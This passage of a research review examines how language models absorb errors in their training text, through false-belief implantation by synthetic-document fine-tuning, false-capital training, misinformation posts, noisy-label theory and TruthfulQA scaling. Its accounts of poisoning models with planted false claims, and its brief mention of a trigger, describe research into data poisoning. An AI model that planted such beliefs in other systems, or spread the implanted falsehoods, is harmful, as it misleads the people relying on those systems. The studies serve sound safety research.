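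Real documents may also contain few clues to their own reliability. In the news articles that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, false events cluster only weakly. Their figures imply that when annotators had marked one event in an article as false, there was only about a 4% chance that they had marked another one as false. This evidence is indirect, because an event marked as false may be one that the article truthfully says did not happen.

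### Whether an implanted belief survives questioning

A model that repeats a false sentence may have learned only its wording. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, which it calls deep belief. The model must use the claim in related tasks, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally much as it represents true statements.

Their main model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. For each false claim, they began with a detailed description of a world in which it was true, including supporting background and consequences. A language model then wrote 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. So half of the training documents supported the false claim, and presumably very few of the web pages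 contradicted it.

They implanted 24 claims, usually one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to violations of basic science. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The tests included:

- writing software for an oven, or a web page with a recipe
- estimating the maintenance budget of a bakery, which depends indirectly on how hot the ovens run
- answering after a warning that recent training had included something false, with an instruction to rely on common sense
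- defending the answer over four turns against another model that pointed out contradictions

Most of the implanted claims passed the tests. The warning reduced the rate of false answers only slightly, and the fine-tuned models often argued back in the debates. For comparison, the researchers gave an unaltered model a persuasive instruction to accept each claim. That model also used the claims in practical tasks, but often abandoned them when challenged. The difference suggests that the challenges were real tests, and that fine-tuning did more than make the model go along with the claims.

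Training was less effective at instilling claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its earlier training still affected its answers in some contexts.

Slocum and colleagues also put a marker at the start of every synthetic document. A model trained without the marker and the ordinary web pages tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations. The model trained with the marker still gave the false answer to questions that didn't include it, so it had evidently learned more than how to imitate a certain kind of document.

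The researchers also compared the varied documents with simple paraphrases of the original description, and concluded that variety was a major reason the claims carried over to related tasks. The reported rates need some caution because another language model judged the answers, and the researchers discarded those that did not clearly favour one side.

### From a false answer to a false decision

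Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a much larger gap between what a model answers and what follows from its answers. They trained eight existing models further on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. For comparison, they trained copies on the same text with the true capitals. Then they used each model in a guessing game:

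1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital of a country and the false one from training.
2. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. The model never sees the board.
3. The program picks the city that best fits the seven answers. The design of the questions lets it correct one wrong answer.

These are the results for four of the models. The first column of percentages shows how often the model preferred the false capital in a direct test:

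| Model | False capital, direct test | False capital in the game (true training) | False capital in the game (false training) | Correct in the game (true training) | Correct in the game (false training) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
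| Kimi Linear, 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The false capitals seldom won in the game, though accuracy fell in all eight models. A direct test, by contrast, would suggest that they had almost completely replaced the true ones. This is partly because a false capital can win the game only if several answers favour it. But the falsehood was already much weaker than in the direct test before the program combined the answers. On single questions that separated the false capital from the true one, the smallest model favoured the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with about 28% for models trained on true facts.

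This seems to conflict with Slocum's finding that implanted claims carry over to practical tasks. However, Tian and Rizoiu's training text only stated each capital, whereas Slocum's documents spelled out what would follow if the claim were true. The studies also differ in how plausible their claims were. The claim that Berlin is the capital of France contradicts knowledge as basic as the law of gravity, and Slocum's models applied such claims least consistently.

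The direct test could also err in the other direction. After 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital. The model's preference for the true capital had shrunk almost to nothing, but the direct test couldn't detect this because it recorded only which capital the model preferred, not by how much.

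Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the damage with true statements. In one experiment, the models' scores on the direct test were almost perfect again after this correction, but their accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false capitals reached 88.4% after the same correction. However, the false belief itself had mostly gone, since the models that had been taught it chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. Their yes-or-no answers had become nearly random, so the correction seems to have damaged their ability to answer such questions. In another experiment, the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, and the models kept most of their accuracy in the game.

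Further training without any correction had different effects in different studies. In Souly's experiments, clean text slowly weakened the trigger. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, training on text that left out the countries concerned increased the number of false capitals from 121 to 146 out of 165 answers. This difference remains unexplained. The false capitals may have persisted because nothing in that text contradicted them, but presumably nothing in Souly's clean text contradicted the trigger either.

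### A real piece of misinformation

Most of these experiments use invented claims. Tian and Rizoiu also used Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires, in which people claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fires of all kinds, and charged 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires on purpose.

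The researchers further trained a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens of text, 1.76% of which came from 100 inserted passages. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Across three training runs, the model asserted in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 false assertions came in response to those.

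Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for the original figure would have missed most of the false answers. To separate the number from the story, the researchers wrote new passages that combined each number with each wording:

| Passages in training | Answers that asserted arrests for arson |
| --- | --- |
| 24 people, charged over deliberately lit fires | 0% |
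| 183 people, charged over deliberately lit fires | 0% |
| 24 people, arrested for arson | 58.3% |
| 183 people, arrested for arson | 66.7% |

The model learned the false story from the wording, even when the number was right. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the difference between the two wordings appeared in all three training runs.

With more training on the original posts, the figure 183 fell from 22 of 48 answers to 3. Tian and Rizoiu also checked whether each reported number exceeded 50 or 100, as a person might when deciding how serious the problem was. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 even as 183 became rarer, because the model replaced it with other large numbers. The posts did not cause all of these errors, since neutral training also led to wrong outcomes in 68 of 96 cases. None of the final models gave the correct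 figure.

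## What this predicts for ordinary text

Ordinary text contains many kinds of error in unknown proportions, unlike training text in which researchers have planted known false facts. The results on noisy labels predict what a language model should do with each kind of error, to the extent that a sentence in a document resembles a label on an image.

### How far text resembles labels

Language models train on the same objective as the classifiers, so their probabilities should match the frequencies in their training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces measurements that fit this prediction. After pretraining, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 70%, for example, were right about 70% of the time.

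The comparison is also weaker because a photograph in a training set has one label, while a page about Australia may mention the capital only in passing, or not at all. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 on paragraphs that listed several facts in random order, and the model could still pick out the most common version of each fact. However, every sentence followed a simple template with the answer at the end, so the paragraphs were much more regular than real text.

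The same question also appears in many wordings, and the most common answer can prevail over the others only if the model treats those wordings alike. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested models on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found that rewording the questions barely changed how truthful the models were. The false answers therefore seem to depend on a question's meaning rather than its exact wording.

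Finally, a model's most probable answer to a question can depend on the kind of text the question appears in. GPT-3's truthfulness on TruthfulQA changed significantly with the instructions that came before the question.

### Predictions for each kind of error

These predictions are for the most probable answer of a base model, one that has had only pretraining:

| Kind of error | Prediction | Evidence |
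| --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered slips | Cancel if enough texts answer the question | Simulated experts (Abreu and colleagues); Krestnikov's random arithmetic errors |
| Guesses about rare facts | Do not cancel, and the model adds wrong guesses of its own | A proof by Kalai and colleagues |
| Shared misconceptions | Reappear wherever they are the most common answer | Clear in the models that Lin and colleagues tested, mixed in later ones |
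| Copied errors | Reappear if the copies outnumber the correct answers | Inferred from the arithmetic of voting |
| Coordinated falsehood | Reappears most easily where little other text covers the subject | Experiments with planted text |
| Outdated claims | Persist until newer text outnumbers them, unless the context gives a date | Inferred from the arithmetic of voting |
| Fiction marked as such | Stays mostly in fictional contexts, but can appear in plain answers | Some of GPT-3's answers; Slocum's marked documents |

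Removing duplicate pages before training would count exact copies of an error only once, but reworded copies would still count separately.

Outdated claims were true when people wrote them. If 10,000 pages name a country's former president and 2,000 name the current one, the former president is the most common answer. Dates in the text help a model separate the two, but a question without a date resembles both sets of pages. Tests go out of date too. According to *DISCO* (2025), the updated version of TruthfulQA omits outdated questions and has 791 questions instead of 817.

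The most common answer to a question can come from fiction if other text rarely addresses the question. When Lin's group asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, its answer was the Three Laws of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's stories.

### Facts that appear only once

Errors can cancel only if several texts contain answers to the same question. A person's birthday may appear just once in the training data, perhaps in an obituary, and if that date is wrong, there are no correct dates to outweigh it.

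Kalai and colleagues prove that rare facts lead to errors even when all the training text is correct. For example, the text might contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 200 of which are the only mention of that person's birthday.

1. Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear only once in a sample estimates how often the next item will be completely new. Here, about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.
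2. The model has no information about these birthdays, so all 365 dates are equally likely.
3. People who write about a birthday usually give a date rather than say that they don't know it. A model that matches the text does the same.
4. Its date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so it gets about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If the other 800 statements were about eight celebrities, 96% of the people would appear only once, but the predicted error rate would still be 20%. That rate applies when each person comes up as often in the questions as in the text.

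The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of statements that appear once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, a billion examples guarantee an error rate of at least 18.9%, but a million guarantee only 7.7%. "At least 20%" is therefore a rounded figure for very large training sets.

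The proof compares writing statements with judging them. It mixes correct statements with an equal number of random false ones and uses the model to judge them, accepting every statement to which the model assigns a probability above a threshold. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when judging. Nothing distinguishes an unseen person's real birthday from an invented one, so the model judges such statements badly and must also write false ones.

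The training text in this example contains no errors, but the model still makes some, so a model can be less accurate than its training text as well as more accurate. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the text contains errors.

A model that said "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday would avoid these errors, but it would no longer match the text. Further training can teach a model to answer this way. Kalai's group argues that the usual tests discourage such answers, because nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for them. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it would score better by abstaining.

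### Misconceptions and larger models

If most text on a question repeats a misconception, a model that learns the text better should repeat the misconception more reliably, just as larger crowds did in the jury examples. TruthfulQA first tested this, using 817 questions that some people answer falsely, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Lin and colleagues tried one set of questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this check.

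At best, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, while one person with internet access was truthful on 94%. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. All the models answered at temperature zero, so giving the most probable answer did not remove these errors.

The scoring explains part of the decline, because it counted evasive or irrelevant answers as truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better,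 so the decline was specific to the original questions. Selecting questions that GPT-3 got wrong doesn't explain the decline either, since it also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used to select them.

More recent base models show the opposite trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 base models on TruthfulQA questions, giving them one true and one false answer to choose from. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, chose the false answer 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The largest, with 72 billion, chose it 12% of the time.

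GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so size alone cannot explain the improvement. Choosing between two answers may be easier than writing one. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, so newer training text may contain its questions and answers, and Canale did not check for this. People may also have written many corrections of famous misconceptions, and larger models may be better at recognising a plain question as the kind that gets a careful answer. This explanation is consistent with the label-noise results, which concern the most common answer in similar contexts, not in all text.

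*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the old and new results. Amin compared test scores for 63 base models and reports that, in most families, truthfulness first fell as the models grew and then rose. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, and two families trained on carefully selected text, Phi and Qwen3, showed no initial fall. If this is right, the choice of training text matters as well as size. But the results for the Pythia family are hard to reconcile with a turning point. Amin puts it at about 3.5 billion parameters, yet also reports that truthfulness fell almost perfectly in step with rising reasoning scores across all eight Pythia models, which go up to 12 billion parameters.

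*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports that accuracy rose with size in every family tested. Models with fewer than a billion parameters scored below chance on TruthfulQA, so the weakest models still chose its false answers more often than random guessing would. The models' typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size, so it is a poor guide to whether an answer is true.

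Further training on human feedback makes models more truthful. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that base models scored substantially lower than chat models of similar general ability. The best chat model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human accuracy. They used a new two-choice version of the test because *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) had shown that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Scores on the two versions agreed closely, so models had probably not exploited this weakness much.

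Canale's fine-tuning experiment suggests that further training helps by getting models to give true answers more often, many of which they had probably learned during pretraining. He trained the Qwen2.5 base models on true answers in some categories of TruthfulQA and tested them on other categories, so the training did not supply answers to the test questions. Each doubling in model size roughly halved the number of examples needed to bring false answers down to 10%, partly because larger models started closer to that level.

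A model that does well on TruthfulQA may still repeat less familiar misconceptions. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested people and language models on 28 statements about autism. The models were wrong 44.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the people. Even GPT-4, which did best among the models and which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, was wrong 41.6% of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may do better.

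### Three ways to exceed one's sources

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can be more accurate than everyone who wrote its training text:

- **Denoising:** the sources make different errors, so the most common answer is right.
- **Selection:** people write mostly about what they know, so most of the text on each subject comes from informed writers.
- **Generalisation:** the model combines facts from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer.

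Only denoising follows from the label-noise results, which take the mixture of right and wrong answers as given. Selection explains why that mixture can be more accurate than the people who produced it, and generalisation concerns questions that nobody has answered.

The researchers tested all three with a knowledge graph, a network of facts that link people, places and other things. They gave everything in it an invented name so that no model could know the facts beforehand. They then simulated experts with some true and some false beliefs, and generated paragraphs from each expert's beliefs.

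In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'. The number of experts matters because with three, there is a 51% chance that none of them knows a particular fact, while with 100, about 20 know it, which is enough for a plurality.

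In the selection experiment, the experts specialised in different parts of the graph. An expert with accuracy s in one part wrote down each fact in that part with probability αs + (1 − α). When α was 1, experts wrote down 90% of the facts in a part where they were 90% accurate, but only 5% where they were 5% accurate. With enough experts and α close to 1, the model was almost always right, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the whole graph. The experiment used only values of α between 0.8 and 1, so it does not show what happens when people write more often about subjects they know less well.

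Selection can work even without a low temperature. Suppose the doctor and the lawyer, who each get half the questions in the other's field right, write 80% of their text in their own field. A model that matches the text is then right 90% of the time (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%), compared with 75% for either of them across both fields. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two sources, this kind of gain requires that the source that is more accurate on a question also writes more about it, on average. That isn't always enough, because a model that matched the text could not exceed the doctor if the doctor were better at everything.

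Abreu and colleagues present selection as a way to overcome shared misconceptions, because informed people can outweigh everyone else by writing more. But their experiment seems to have given each expert separate random errors, so it did not test this directly. Shared misconceptions are harder to outweigh than random errors. If 19 people hold the same false belief and one expert knows the truth, the expert must write more than 19 times as much on the subject as each of the others for the truth to become the most common answer.

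To test generalisation, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, such as the birthplace of a book's author. In training, both steps always came from the same expert's field. On new questions that crossed fields, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's accuracy to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised accuracy above 60%. The experts wrote nothing false in this test, so it shows that a model can combine knowledge but not that it can correct errors this way.

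### How much human error cancels

Some evidence suggests that many human errors cancel out. A majority vote halved the error rate of crowd workers who labelled photographs, and a chess model trained on weak players' games outplayed those players. People also tend to write about subjects they know. Larger base models now do better than smaller ones on TruthfulQA.

However, Abreu and colleagues argue that people outside a field often share the same misconceptions about it. Copying also makes some errors appear many more times than the number of people who originally made them. Base models still need further training to approach the truthfulness of chat models.

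Most errors in a body of text could cancel out even if most of the errors a model still makes are ones that many writers share. Suppose the text answers each of 1,000 questions 100 times. On 950 of the questions, 10% of the answers are scattered mistakes. On the other 50 questions, 70% of the answers repeat the same misconception.

| | Wrong answers in the text | Questions the model gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
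| 950 questions with scattered slips | 9,500 | 0 |
| 50 questions with a misconception | 3,500 | 50 |
| Total | 13,000 (13%) | 50 (5%) |

In this example, 73% of the errors in the text are slips, and a model that always gives the most common answer corrects all of them. The model's error rate is less than half that of the text, but all its errors are shared misconceptions.

None of these studies measured the real proportions of different answers in training text. TruthfulQA cannot be used to estimate them, because Lin and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people get wrong. Researchers would have to take a random sample of the questions that people write about and count how often the training text gives each answer.
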